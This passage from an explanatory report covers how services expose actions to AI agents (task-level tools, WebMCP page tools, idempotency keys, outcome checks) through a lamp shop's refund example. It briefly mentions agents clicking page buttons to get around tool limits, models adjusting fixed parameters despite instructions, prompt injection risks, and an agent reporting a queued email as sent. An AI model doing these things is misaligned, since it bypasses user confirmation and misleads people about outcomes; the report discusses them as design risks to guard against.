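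Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends a few tools for specific, high-impact workflows. It suggests replacing `list_users`, `list_events` and `create_event` with a single `schedule_event` that finds a free time and books it. It also suggests replacing three tools for a customer's record, transactions and notes with `get_customer_context`, which compiles the recent and relevant parts. Partee similarly recommends dividing work into tasks, such as "Track this order and return a report", rather than capabilities, such as "Get order ID".

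Anthropic derived much of its advice from repeated tests on its own internal tools. The tests used realistic tasks, such as finding out why a customer was charged three times and whether anyone else was affected. On tasks held back from tuning, tools that Claude had revised did better than versions researchers had written by hand. Because these tests used Anthropic's own tools and model, a shop serving unknown assistants would have to run similar tests with several assistants.

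### Names, inputs, errors and results

The wording of each action's name and description still affects how well agents use it. Anthropic suggests prefixes that show a tool's service and resource, as in `asana_projects_search`. Whether these labels work better as prefixes or suffixes varies by model. After launching web search, the company found that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, and fixed this by improving the tool's description. AAIF reports that, across more than 20,000 of Arcade's tool evaluations, the description affected tool selection more than the name did. Rewriting descriptions alone cut errors roughly tenfold, although Arcade sells tools for agents and the article doesn't explain how it counted errors. OpenAI's *Function calling* suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the text given to the model.

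OpenAI also advises developers not to ask a model for values that their code already has. Its example is a refund function, `submit_refund()`, that takes no order number because the user picked the order from an earlier menu. The order number is then a hidden parameter, which the code supplies and the model never sees. Microsoft's *Using Codes to Increase Adherence to Prompts* (2026) warns that models may "helpfully" adjust parameters despite written instructions, so instructions are a weaker way to fix a value. The lamp shop can hide the customer's identity, the amount and the card, but not the order number, because the customer named the order in a conversation that only the host can see.

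The remaining inputs should make invalid calls difficult. OpenAI points out that a light switch with separate "on" and "off" inputs lets a model set both to true. `request_refund` accepts only three reasons, to limit invalid calls in the same way.

A conventional API can return a bare error code because a developer has written code to handle it. In Cronofy's view, an error message to an agent is a prompt, so it should explain how to fix the problem. Gaikwad would put less trust in prose, which models follow unevenly, and more in fields such as `retryable`. The two fit together easily. If a customer asks too late, the shop could return:

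```json
{
  "code": "REFUND_WINDOW_CLOSED",
  "retryable": false,
  "message": "Order 988 is 41 days old and refunds close after 30. Tell the customer, and offer a repair through start_repair."
}
```

Gaikwad also recommends reporting every invalid field at once, which saves the agent from discovering them one failed call at a time.

Results also take up space in the model's context on every later turn, so they need a limit. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, caps each tool result at 25,000 tokens by default. In another Anthropic example, a detailed result about a Slack conversation takes 206 tokens and a concise one takes 72. The concise version leaves out the identifiers that an agent needs to fetch replies, so the tool lets the agent choose either version. Anthropic also found that replacing long random identifiers with readable names, or even simple numbers, made Claude more precise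 when retrieving information. For a refund, the shop only needs to return the refund number, the amount, the status and how to check on the refund later.

### Unforeseen uses and upkeep

A curated set of actions handles only the requests its designers foresaw. If a customer bought two lamps in one order and one arrived broken, `request_refund` cannot return half the money. The agent may well identify the right refund but have no way to issue it. A general API with an amount field would have handled the case even if nobody at the shop had planned for it.

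Task-level actions also take more work to build and maintain than generated wrappers. BloodHound's server ended up with more code than the simple wrapper the team started with. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) shows that the work can recur even if the product stays the same. Claude Code originally had a to-do list tool, with regular reminders, to keep the model on track. Newer models treated the reminders as instructions to stick to the list even when they needed to change course, so the team replaced the tool.

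The usual reply is to make the narrow actions the default and offer a wider layer under separate permission. BloodHound kept a tool for raw queries in Cypher, a language for searching graphs, but made it read-only, limited its scope and marked it as a last resort. More specific tools handle common queries, such as finding what a given account can reach. Salesforce's *Best Practices* describes four ready-made servers that divide access more formally: one only reads records, one creates and updates them, one only deletes them, and one does everything. On all four, each call still runs with the permissions of the user who authorized the connection.

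BloodHound's escape hatch is easier to justify than a shop's, since a bad query there changes no data. A wider layer that moves money needs its own authorization. The lamp shop could give ordinary customers' assistants `request_refund` and let trade customers apply for a separate credential to an API that accepts partial refunds. That API would apply the same 30-day limit and ceiling, and neither layer would expose the three internal routes. Anthropic recommends tracking tool calls to find sequences worth combining. If the shop did this and found that trade customers kept refunding one item out of several, it would have good reason to add an item number to `request_refund`.

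## The case for actions declared by the web page

The refund endpoint and `request_refund` both let agents request refunds without going through the shop's website. A customer signs in to the website, opens order 1042, picks a reason from a menu and clicks "Request refund", and the page sends the request to the public refund endpoint. Another view is that agents should use the website too, because the shop has already decided there what a customer can do and in what order.

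### Agents that click and type

An agent can use the website without any help from the shop. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes how ChatGPT reads the screen, clicks and types in the apps and websites a user allows, including sites where the user has already signed in. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* calls this actuation. The agent encounters the same things a person would, such as the sign-in form, the 30-day limit and a box that reads "Refund €80 to your card?". The shop may not know that the visitor is an agent.

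The agent has to work out what each control does, though. Search Engine Journal reports that a changed button label, an unexpected pop-up or a custom date picker can confuse agents. If the shop renames its button "Get my money back", customers will still understand it, but an agent may not recognize it. The agent can also misread the page at each click.

Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* gives the example of an appointment-booking page where an agent can either sort through more than 40 page elements to find the right slot or choose among three tools that the page declares. Chrome and OpenAI both say that declared tools are faster and more reliable, but in August Search Engine Journal found no performance comparisons in their official materials.

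### How a page registers a tool

WebMCP lets the page state what its controls are for. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, the draft specification, compares such a page to an MCP server whose tools run in the page's own script instead of on a backend. Each tool has the same parts as an MCP tool, plus a callback, which is the function that runs when an agent calls the tool. The lamp shop could put this on the page for order 1042:

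```js
const controller = new AbortController();

await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "request_refund",
  description: "Request a full refund for order 1042, open on this page.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      reason: { type: "string", enum: ["damaged", "late", "unwanted"] }
    },
    required: ["reason"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
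  execute: async ({ reason }) => submitRefund("1042", reason)
}, { signal: controller.signal });
```

`submitRefund` is the function that already runs when a customer clicks the button. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, document the calls that make up the rest of the cycle:

1. The page calls `registerTool`, and the browser adds the tool to its list for that page.
2. An agent, for example in a browser extension, fetches the list with `getTools`. A `toolchange` event signals that the list has changed.
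3. The agent calls `executeTool` with the tool and its arguments, here the reason "damaged".
4. The browser runs the callback inside the page. The request to the shop's server uses the customer's signed-in session, so the agent needs no separate credential.
5. The callback's result goes back to the agent. If the call makes the browser load a new page, the agent gets `null` instead.
6. The tool disappears when the page closes, or earlier if the page calls `controller.abort()`.

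The page can fill in details that an MCP server has to get from the model. Here it supplies the order number, and `submitRefund` can also create the key that prevents a second payment. The order number needs to be fixed in the callback because the customer and the agent share the page. If the callback refunded whichever order was open, a customer who clicked on another order just before it ran could get the wrong refund.

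The fifth step can leave the agent unsure what happened. Many shops show a "thank you" page after a purchase or refund, and loading that page may turn the result into `null`. The agent then has to read the new page to find out whether the refund went through. Cancelling a call is also uncertain. The callback receives a signal it can use to stop its network request, but the shop's server may have already started the refund.

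A page may not need any script for an ordinary form. In Chrome's declarative version, the developer adds attributes such as `toolname` and `tooldescription` to the form's HTML. The unofficial guide *WebMCP* says the group is still exploring this version and the specification defines only the scripted one.

Browsers also limit which sites can see a tool. If the shop embeds a payment form from its card processor, that form can register tools only if the shop's page permits it. The shop's page can then see those tools only if it requests them and the processor has listed the shop's site as an allowed caller.

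### A draft that keeps changing

Early versions of WebMCP used `navigator.modelContext`. In web programming, `navigator` represents the browser and `document` represents one page. Tools belong to a page, so the old name caused trouble when one page replaced another. W3C TAG's *Question*, put to the group that reviews web designs, asks whether `navigator.modelContext` should then return a new object or keep the old one and quietly reset it. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has since replaced the old name with `document.modelContext`, according to Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 61186*. A page that checks only for the old name will now find nothing and register no tools, possibly without an error.

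The current documentation uses `document.modelContext`. Lumar, which makes software for auditing websites, lists a draft dated 24 November 2026. The draft comes from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), but it is not a W3C standard or on the standards track. Smaller details are still changing too. Shopify's *Web MCP tools* warns that Chrome 153 requires arguments as a string and rejects objects, with a switch to objects planned for version 155.

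### From preview to live shops

Chrome announced an early preview on 10 February 2026 and opened an origin trial on 9 June, starting with Chrome 149. An origin trial lets websites use an experimental browser feature with real visitors for a limited time. Chromestatus, Chrome's feature tracker, lists the trial as running until Chrome 156, with a general release estimated for Chrome 157.

In August, live sites began to support the proposal, as did an agent that people could use on them. Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* announced ten tools for every Liquid storefront, which Shopify renders for merchants, and for a preview of Hydrogen, its framework for custom storefronts. The next day, Cloudflare released a developer preview for sites that use its network. Rowe's *Give any website a WebMCP interface* explains that the site owner turns on a setting, and Cloudflare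 then inserts one line into each page to load a script that registers the tools. On 25 August, OpenAI added Site tools, its version of WebMCP, to the browser in the ChatGPT desktop app. At launch, Site tools required particular models and were not available in Enterprise or Edu workspaces.

Support is still narrow. On 5 November the unofficial guide listed origin trials in Chrome and Edge, an experiment in Brave, and support in the ChatGPT app. Search Engine Journal reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was neutral and that WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, opposed the proposal, citing concerns including privacy, security and portability. The guide describes both positions as under discussion. So a shop that adds WebMCP tools still needs a page that agents can use by clicking.

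### Stopping at the checkout

One of Shopify's ten original tools, `proceed_to_checkout`, checks that the cart isn't empty and then takes the shopper to the checkout page. It doesn't place the order, so if an agent has chosen the wrong lamp, or three instead of one, the shopper sees the mistake before paying. A successful call guarantees only that the browser shows a checkout page, which both the agent and the shopper can confirm by looking.

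This makes it a good model for actions that are hard to reverse. The agent does the tedious part, and a person takes the final step on a page designed for that purpose. The lamp shop could do the same with a tool that opens the refund form for order 1042, fills in the reason, and lets the customer submit it.

However, even without a tool for placing the order, an agent can often do so by clicking the button on the page it has just opened. Shopify tells agents not to work around a tool by operating the page's controls, but it doesn't control the agents.

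In September Shopify announced WebMCP support for checkout. Eligible checkout pages now offer `complete_checkout`, which places the order after the buyer confirms it. `proceed_to_checkout` still only takes the agent to the checkout page, but the agent can now continue there with another tool. Agents previously couldn't order without the buyer's approval because they had no tool for placing orders. The confirmation requirement now serves that purpose, so it matters who collects the confirmation. If the agent's host collects it, the merchant has to trust the host's report that the buyer confirmed. Some checkouts, such as those for business customers, still have no tools, so the buyer has to finish on the page.

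Shopify's cart tools address the risk of conflicting changes when an agent and a shopper use the same page. `update_cart` replaces the whole cart with the items the agent sends. If the shopper has changed the cart since the agent last read it, the tool changes nothing and returns the current version. Without that check, an agent working from an old copy could delete a lamp that the shopper had just added.

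### Only while the page is open

A WebMCP tool stops working once its page closes. If a refund takes three days, the customer's agent cannot use the page's tools to check on it unless somebody reopens the page. The agent also has to visit a page to learn which tools it offers. An MCP server has neither limitation.

Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* recommends MCP, which lets an agent manage the checkout from its own server, and reserves WebMCP for agents already working in the buyer's browser. Agents can also cancel a checkout through MCP, but not through the WebMCP tools.

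Chrome presents tying tools to the page as an advantage. According to its documentation, the site keeps its own design and tools run visibly, so users can see that a task has gone as expected. In a comparison that Search Engine Journal quotes, Chrome tells site owners that with WebMCP "the agent is a guest on your platform". But visibility helps only if someone is watching, and an open page doesn't prove that anyone is. Rowe notes that Cloudflare's tools behave the same way in a cloud browser without a screen.

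### The whole session

With an MCP server, the lamp shop can give an assistant a credential that allows only refunds. A WebMCP callback runs with the customer's own session, which may also allow the agent to change the delivery address or delete the account. The shop's server may be unable to tell the agent's request from the customer's. Shopify asks agents to sign their browser requests with Web Bot Auth, which lets automated visitors identify themselves, but signing does not limit what the session permits.

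Agents that click also inherit the session, so this part of the objection isn't specific to WebMCP. But a declared tool can also skip checks that a clicking agent would meet. The hope stated on Chromestatus is that most tools will be thin wrappers around code the page already runs. If the confirmation box appears before `submitRefund` runs, a tool that calls `submitRefund` directly bypasses the box. On the staff page, a callback that used the payment route directly would skip the refund rules too.

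A tool might not correspond to anything on the page. One of Cloudflare's tool packs registers every tool listed by the site's own MCP server, then sends calls to that server with the visitor's session. This pack is on by default once the site owner enables WebMCP. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that tools can expose functions the page doesn't otherwise offer, and names data theft and prompt injection as risks.

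OpenAI responds by putting checks in the host. ChatGPT asks for permission before it interacts with a site, reviews each tool call and the data it would send, and asks the user to confirm purchases, deletions and messages. Text from a website or tool cannot authorize any of these actions. Users can also turn Site tools off. The built-in browser keeps its sign-ins separate from Chrome's, so an agent there does not automatically get access to every account the user has open elsewhere.

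Chrome for Developers (2026) says that nobody can guarantee safety inside a language model, and asks site owners to mark tools that only read data and tools that return text from outsiders, such as product reviews. Chrome later added `consequentialHint`, used in the refund example, so that browsers and agents can require confirmation for serious actions. A page can omit or misstate these hints. The draft also lets a tool request input from the user during a call.

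These replies reduce the risk, but most of the protection depends on the agent's software, and another assistant may have none of OpenAI's checks. The refund endpoint's own limits would still apply, and the lamp shop could also require the customer to sign in again before changing an address or deleting an account.

### Who chooses the actions

OpenAI told developers that "you define exactly how they can use your app" when it announced a WebMCP developer challenge, as quoted by Search Engine Journal. If a shop runs on a hosted platform, the platform may define this instead of the shop. In *Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP*, the newsletter nekuda reported that Shopify had added WebMCP tools to stores before any public announcement. The newsletter checked more than ten stores, including Reebok and Fenty Beauty, and found the same tools on all of them.

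When a platform supplies the tools for its stores, a small merchant gets working tools without hiring a developer, and an agent that has learned one store's tools can use another store's. Some of the merchant's choices still apply when an agent uses the tools. If a store's theme opens a side panel when the cart changes, the panel also opens when an agent changes the cart.

But the merchant may not get to decide where an agent should stop. Shopify's reference now lists 17 tools, and a merchant who was happy with ten tools that stopped short of payment may find that one on the checkout page places orders. In August, Search Engine Journal found nothing in Shopify's documentation about whether merchants could turn off individual tools or edit their descriptions. The current reference explains how to turn off the storefront tools, but only for Hydrogen sites. Cloudflare leaves more to the site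 owner, who has to enable WebMCP and can choose the packs. If the lamp shop moved to a hosted platform, it would need to check which tools appeared on its pages and test them with a real order before relying on them.

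## The case for interfaces that account for outcomes

A test with a real order shows that a tool worked once. The same call can fail a week later, or succeed while the agent receives an error. Supporters of a fourth approach think handling these cases matters more than the choice between existing routes, task-level actions and page tools. They want every action that changes something to leave the agent with a safe next step, however the call turns out.

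### Why a listed action can fail

A host can keep offering a withdrawn tool until its copy of the tool list expires. A service may also list actions that it will refuse. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a work-order system for companies with many stores, in which everyone at a company sees all the tools published for that company. A clerk's agent can see the tool for changing brand settings but can't use it. Pan and Hou chose this so that the agent can explain the refusal to the clerk.

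The order may have changed since the agent last read it. While the agent waits for the customer to approve the tool call, an employee might refund order 1042 over the phone. Permissions can also change during that wait, for instance if the customer disconnects the agent from the shop.

The shop may also complete only part of the work, such as the payment without the ledger entry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) adds a case in which the work is complete but the agent can't see it yet. Large services keep several copies of their data, and a copy that hasn't received the update will still list order 1042 as "delivered" just after the refund.

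A lost response is the hardest case. The shop accepts the request, sends the €80 and writes a reply, and then the connection drops. The assistant sees a timeout, just as it would if the request had never reached the shop.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe this as a split between two channels. A call changes the world through the effect channel, and the agent hears about it through the response channel. They call a tool atomic if

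r ≡ (S → S′)

where S is the state of the world before the call, S′ is the state after it, and r is the response. In words, the response always matches what the call did. They argue that agent software commonly assumes this of every tool, even though services on a network often break it.

### Acknowledgements from lower layers

Saltzer, Reed and Clark described the general problem in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. Even if the network checks every packet, the file can arrive damaged because a disk misread it or a machine along the way garbled it in memory. This had happened at MIT, where programmers relied on a network that checked each packet between one machine and the next. A faulty gateway swapped bytes while copying data internally, where no check applied, and gradually corrupted an operating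 system's source files.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" concludes that only the programs at the two ends of a file transfer can check it completely, for example by comparing the stored copy with the original. Checks in the lower layers are useful if they reduce the number of retries, but they can't replace the final check. The same reasoning applies to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, notified the sender when it had delivered a message to the receiving computer. Applications had little use for this, because they needed to know whether that computer had acted on the message.

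A refund passes through several such layers. The network can confirm that the request arrived, the web server that it accepted the request, and the card processor that it has queued the payment. All three can happen before the customer receives any money. The refund ends at the customer's card account, which the shop can't read, so the processor's confirmation of payment is the best evidence the shop can offer. The shop's reply should therefore name the step it confirms, since "accepted by the shop" and "paid by the card processor" justify different messages to the customer.

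### Callable and operable tools

In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) calls a tool callable if an agent can find the operation, write a valid request and get a valid reply. A tool is operable to the extent that its interface exposes or enforces what the agent needs to continue safely when something goes wrong. The shop's original `refund_order` is callable, but its definition doesn't help an agent after a timeout.

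Wang's formal definition compares two histories, h and h′. A history is everything that has happened so far, including events the agent did not see. In slightly simplified notation, Γ(h) is what the interface shows the agent after history h, and A(h) is the set of next steps that are safe and fit the task's policy. The interface creates operational ambiguity when two conditions hold:

Γ(h) = Γ(h′)

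A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

The first line means that the agent sees the same thing after either history, and the second means that no next step is safe after both. In the refund example, the shop has paid in h but not in h′, and the agent sees a timeout either way. Sending the refund again is wrong after h but necessary after h′. A stronger model may better estimate which history is more likely, but it can't guarantee the right step because it receives the same information after both.

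A service can remove the ambiguity by changing the interface so that either condition fails. Writing Γ′ and A′ for the changed interface, it can aim for

Γ′(h) ≠ Γ′(h′)

which means that the agent can now tell the histories apart, for instance by looking up the refund's status. Or it can aim for

A′(h) ∩ A′(h′) ≠ ∅

which means that at least one next step is safe after both, even if the agent never learns which one happened. A retry that the shop recognizes as a repeat has this property.

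Whether a case is ambiguous in Wang's sense depends heavily on the task's policy. An agent that doesn't know whether a refund went through can usually stop and refer the customer to the shop's staff. If the policy accepts that ending, A(h) and A(h′) share a step, so there is no ambiguity. Wang counts safe refusal and escalation as correct where the policy requires them. A shop with a policy of sending every timeout to its staff therefore avoids ambiguity under this definition, but it pays them to check outcomes that its interface could have reported.

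### The cost of 100 lost replies

Suppose customers' assistants request 10,000 refunds of €80 each, and 100 of the replies get lost. In 60 of those cases the shop had already paid. In the other 40 it had not. The outcome depends on what the assistants do after a timeout, assuming that every retry gets through:

| Rule after a timeout | Paid twice | Left unpaid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retry | 60 | 0 | €804,800 |
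| Never retry | 0 | 40 | €796,800 |
| Retry with a key that the shop recognizes | 0 | 0 | €800,000 |

Always retrying costs the shop €4,800 (60 × €80). Never retrying leaves 40 customers short by €3,200 in total, and the assistants may tell the other 60 that their refunds failed when the money is on its way.

Mixing the two rules reduces one error only by increasing the other. If assistants retry a random share p of the lost calls, the shop pays about 60p customers twice and leaves about 40(1 − p) unpaid. At p = 0.5, it makes about 30 double payments and misses about 20 payments.

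With a key, each assistant sends the same identifier on the original call and the retry. In 60 cases the shop finds that key beside a completed refund and returns the refund's details. In the other 40 it finds no completed refund and issues one. The assistant can retry every time without knowing whether the refund was already completed.

Lost replies affect only 1% of the refunds in this example, so a shop that tested its tool on 30 orders would have about a 74% chance of seeing none.

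### Checks before the call

Some remedies apply before the agent acts. In his 2000 dissertation, Roy Fielding defined REST, the style that many web APIs claim to follow. One of its principles, hypermedia, is that each response includes links or forms for what the client can do next. The shop's description of order 1042 would include a refund action only while the order qualifies. Similarly, a search for overdue maintenance tickets in Pan and Hou's system returns each ticket with the actions available on it, such as updating or closing it.

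Such a list shows whether the shop could refund an order when it sent the list. It also helps somewhat if the reply to a refund request is lost. If the agent reads the order again and the refund action is no longer listed, the refund may have gone through, but the 30 days may also have run out.

Design by contract, a software design method Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s, sets conditions on both sides of a call. The caller must meet the precondition, and the routine must then deliver the postcondition. Meyer advised against testing the precondition again inside the routine, because the contract already makes the caller responsible for it. The shop can't hold an external agent to a contract, so `request_refund` checks each order's eligibility itself.

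An enforced precondition makes it safe to attempt the call whether or not the order still qualifies, because a refused call changes nothing. A published postcondition helps the agent work out afterwards which sequence of events occurred, if the agent can read the state that the postcondition describes.

Version checks work like the safeguard in Shopify's `update_cart`. The shop rejects a write if order 1042's version number has changed since the agent last read it, so the agent can safely attempt the write after either history. Wang scores whether an agent reached the requested state separately from whether it acted correctly, so an agent that stops because the version has changed can still count as correct.

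A version check also blocks an accidental second refund, because the first one changed the order's version. But the agent learns from the refusal only that the order has changed. Its own earlier call or a member of staff might have changed it, so the agent still needs to look up what happened.

A preview shows what a call would do without executing it. When an agent asks Pan and Hou's system to create a ticket for "downtown branch", the preview shows the matching store, a confidence of 0.95 and who would get the job. The agent can use this to catch a misunderstood request before it takes effect, but a preview doesn't help after a timeout.

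Previews also go out of date. If a call needs a manager's approval, Pan and Hou's system saves the inputs and later runs the call with exactly those, but the store's circumstances can change while the manager decides. The service can detect such changes by including a version number in the preview and checking it when the call runs.

### Repeating a call safely

An idempotency key makes it safe to retry a request whether or not the first attempt took effect, but only while the service stores the key and the caller reuses it correctly. Pan and Hou require keys for every tool that changes data. Their system computes each key from selected inputs and, by default, returns the first result for any repeat within 24 hours. A retry after 25 hours would therefore run the action again. A user who wants two identical tickets on the same day might get only one.

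Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute their key from four values:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash function turns the same inputs into the same short code. The payload is the call's arguments, and the last value is the time rounded to a fixed interval. If the interval were an hour, a call at 13:59 and its retry at 14:01 would get different keys, so the shop would treat the retry as a new refund. It's safer for the caller's software to create one key for each intended refund and save it before sending the request.

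`request_refund` avoids the problem by allowing only one refund per order, so the order number serves as the key. This wouldn't suit trade customers, who may legitimately request two separate €40 refunds on one order and would need a separate key for each request. MCP's `idempotentHint` annotation can label a tool as safe to repeat, but the server's code still has to make that true.

Some idempotent actions are still unsafe to retry. Setting a delivery address twice has the same effect as setting it once. But suppose the first request stalls, the assistant's retry succeeds, and the customer then corrects the address. If the stalled request arrives now, it puts the old address back.

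*Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) distinguishes a legal API call from a valid step towards what the user wanted. A late overwrite can be a legal call even though it repeats an intention the agent has already carried out. Out of 156 recorded histories, a check based only on the tool's physical behaviour rejected 6, while one that also tracked intentions rejected 20. The shop could stop the late address change with a version check, or by keeping a record that it had already completed the request with that key.

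The same research also found that waiting for the original call is justified for file tools whose writes can be left half done. With these tools, a retry should join the call already in progress. If a tool is atomic and repeating the call makes no difference, waiting for a reply that may never come delays the task without making it safer.

### Finding out what happened

A durable task handle is an identifier for a job that the service keeps on record after the connection drops. Wang separates resumability from durability, which people often combine. An agent can resume a job after an interruption if it still has a stable identifier for it, while the job is durable if its state survives the loss of the process running it. If a shop kept task numbers only in one server's memory, an agent could resume a job after a dropped connection, but not after the server process was lost.

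A task handle can help in both of Wang's ways. The agent can look up the job's status to tell the histories apart, and it can continue the same job without starting another. But if the lost reply contained the handle, the agent has nothing to look up. The shop can fix this by letting agents search for refunds by order number.

The agent can distinguish the histories most directly by checking the final state against the postcondition. This is the end-to-end check that Saltzer, Reed and Clark described. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper that automates it. After an unclear response, the wrapper waits briefly and runs a read-only check that returns true, false or unknown. If the result is true, the wrapper reports success; if false, it retries with the same key; if unknown, it checks again until it reaches its limit.

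They tested the wrapper in a simulator with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, where the probability of a timeout was 35%, agents without the wrapper repeated an effect in 72% of the customer runs and 76% of the invoice runs. The wrapper cut both figures to 20%. At the lowest fault level, it cut them from 20% and 32% to zero.

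The comparison favours the wrapper because the other agents had instructions to retry without checking and to omit keys. The benefit is also less certain than Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues suggest. They call the drop in duplicates significant in every setting, but two of the six p-values (0.0502 and 0.0622) are just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

In a separate run on the customer task, agents that checked but never retried had about 80% success and 20% duplicates, compared with about 72% and 28% for the full wrapper. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues regard the two results as comparable and credit most of the improvement to checking.

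Their customer task also shows how easily a postcondition can omit a requirement. The agent must send exactly one welcome message, but the formal condition covers only the customer's status and activation date. At the highest fault level, the wrapped agent succeeded on every customer task by the study's measure, yet repeated an effect in a fifth of the runs. For the lamp shop, "the customer has received €80" would be a similarly weak condition, because it's also true of a customer who has received €160.

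A check can also do harm if it reads an outdated copy of the data. The agent doesn't see the first refund and sends a second. Combining the check with a key covers this case, since the shop would recognize the retry.

### Undoing effects and holding them back

Compensation is a later action that reverses an earlier one, such as cancelling a hotel booking. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed it in *Sagas* (1987) for long-running database work. Compensation doesn't show which history occurred, and it makes a risky step acceptable only if the policy tolerates a temporary error and the reversal works. Reversing an action without knowing whether it happened creates the same ambiguity again. If the shop never paid an €80 refund, an assistant that "reverses" it would charge the customer €80. The reversal should therefore identify a particular refund and do nothing if that refund doesn't exist. Even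 then, recovering a double payment may require the customer's cooperation.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation with delay. Atomix is software that sits between an agent and its tools and groups several calls into a transaction, a set of steps that should take effect together. It treats each call according to its effect:

- It runs reversible actions at once and keeps a way to undo them.
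- It holds bufferable actions, such as changes to local files, until the transaction commits.
- It also holds irreversible actions, such as emails, until that point.

In one Atomix example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the unsent email. Before committing, it checks that nobody has changed what the agent read and that no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. The agent can therefore prepare the email safely whether or not the bookings succeed.

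Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 emails that should not have been sent, because something later cancelled the workflow. Atomix released none of them. A system that relied on compensation released 400, and one that restored a saved state and replayed the work released 200. Two other methods also released none once the researchers configured them for email, so Atomix's main advantage over them was that it needed less code. When the researchers gave the emails the wrong effect class, Atomix released 300.

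They also simulated the lost-response case on retail customer-service tasks, injecting faults at a rate of 10% after an action took effect but before the reply arrived. Atomix finished 63% of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 30% without any transaction system. Replaying from a saved state reached 57%, which is too close to Atomix's result to tell the two apart with only 30 tasks.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. It makes local changes in a separate copy of the files and holds messages and other outside effects in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. When a crash leaves it unclear whether a send finished, Cordon sends again only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise it records the case for audit or compensation, so some tasks remain unresolved until somebody investigates.

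Holding back an effect also has limits. When Atomix holds an email, the agent receives a response that the email is queued. An agent that then reports it as sent has mistaken a lower layer's acknowledgement for the outcome. Some calls have to run immediately because the agent needs a result, such as a booking reference, that doesn't exist until they run.

Delay also can't make two irreversible effects succeed or fail together. If a transaction has to send two payments through different services, the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no software above the tools can prevent this unless the services support a joint commit. Often the best a designer can do is choose the order of the steps. If the lamp shop waits for the processor's confirmation before emailing "You have been refunded", a failure between the two steps means the customer gets no email rather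 than a false one.

### What MCP supplies

MCP's July 2026 revision addresses some of these failures. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe list lifetimes, which can reduce calls to withdrawn tools if servers keep the lifetimes short. However, an order can still change while the list stays the same.

After checking the order, the shop could use the protocol's mid-call questions to ask "Refund €80 to your original card?" It should ask before it moves any money, so that losing the question does no harm. It also has to check the order again when the client repeats the call with the answer. If the reply to that second call gets lost, the assistant again can't tell whether the refund went through.

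For longer jobs, Tasks provides durable handles and ways to read a job's status, update it or cancel it. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) describe Tasks as an official extension that they want to develop further before moving it into the specification. They also plan events that a server can send when something changes, so that clients don't have to keep checking. A shop can't yet assume that every customer's host supports Tasks.

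Wang points out that none of this defines what an action means in a particular service. The lamp shop still has to decide whether a repeated call is for the same refund, when to allow a retry, when to reject an outdated request, and what evidence proves that the customer has been paid.

The shop also can't rely on the software around the agent. The verification wrapper, Atomix and Cordon all run between the agent and its tools, and the owner of an external service can't install them in a customer's assistant. The owner can, however, supply what such software needs, such as keys, a status lookup and a way to cancel.

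For unknown assistants, the most dependable remedies are those that make a step safe whether or not an earlier attempt succeeded, because the shop's own code enforces them. For example, a limit of one refund per order protects the shop from an assistant that retries carelessly. A status lookup helps only if the assistant uses it and interprets the answer correctly.

### What the mechanisms cost

Pan and Hou compared their interface with a conventional API on 50 tasks. Their interface raised the success rate from 64% to 88%, but it also raised the average time per task from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds and average token use from 1,840 to 2,520. Elsewhere they estimate that fewer retries save time and tokens over a whole task, which conflicts with these measurements.

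The higher success rate is also hard to credit to previews or verification. The interface lets agents write "downtown branch" where the conventional API needs an exact identifier, and errors from invented identifiers fell from 14 to 2. Only 13 of the system's 85 tools check their results after running.

Approvals add waiting time. In Chen and colleagues' tests on 45 risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when a person approved each workflow. Rejecting the workflows brought the average down to 23.6 seconds, because those tasks ended early.

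The larger burden may be describing each action correctly. Atomix adds only microseconds to a call, but someone has to list the data each tool touches and say whether its effects are reversible. When the researchers made those lists too narrow, conflicting changes got through in 66 of 200 trials. Wang adds that developers can't always recover such facts from an old system automatically. Someone who knows the lamp shop's accounts has to decide what counts as a completed refund.

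For `request_refund`, the protections that are easiest to build are also the most useful. A single database rule can limit each order to one refund, and a lookup by order number only reads data. A preview would add a call but give the customer little new information, because the refund is always the full price. If the shop adds partial refunds, the assistant would choose the amount and might have misunderstood which lamp arrived broken, so showing the customer the item and the amount before issuing the refund would be worth the extra call.

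## How many actions to show, and at what level

Idempotency keys and status lookups can protect a refund whether the lamp shop exposes its public API or a single `request_refund` action. They don't settle how many actions an agent should see, or how much each one should do. The debate often merges three variables: how many actions exist, how many have their definitions in the model's context at once, and how much work each one does. A service can change some of these without changing the others:

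| Change | Actions that exist | Definitions in view | Work done by each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out rarely used endpoints | Fewer | Fewer | Same |
| Let the agent search for tools | Same | Fewer | Same |
| Replace five calls with `request_refund` | Fewer | Fewer | More |
| Put every operation behind one tool with an `action` input | Same | One long definition | Same |

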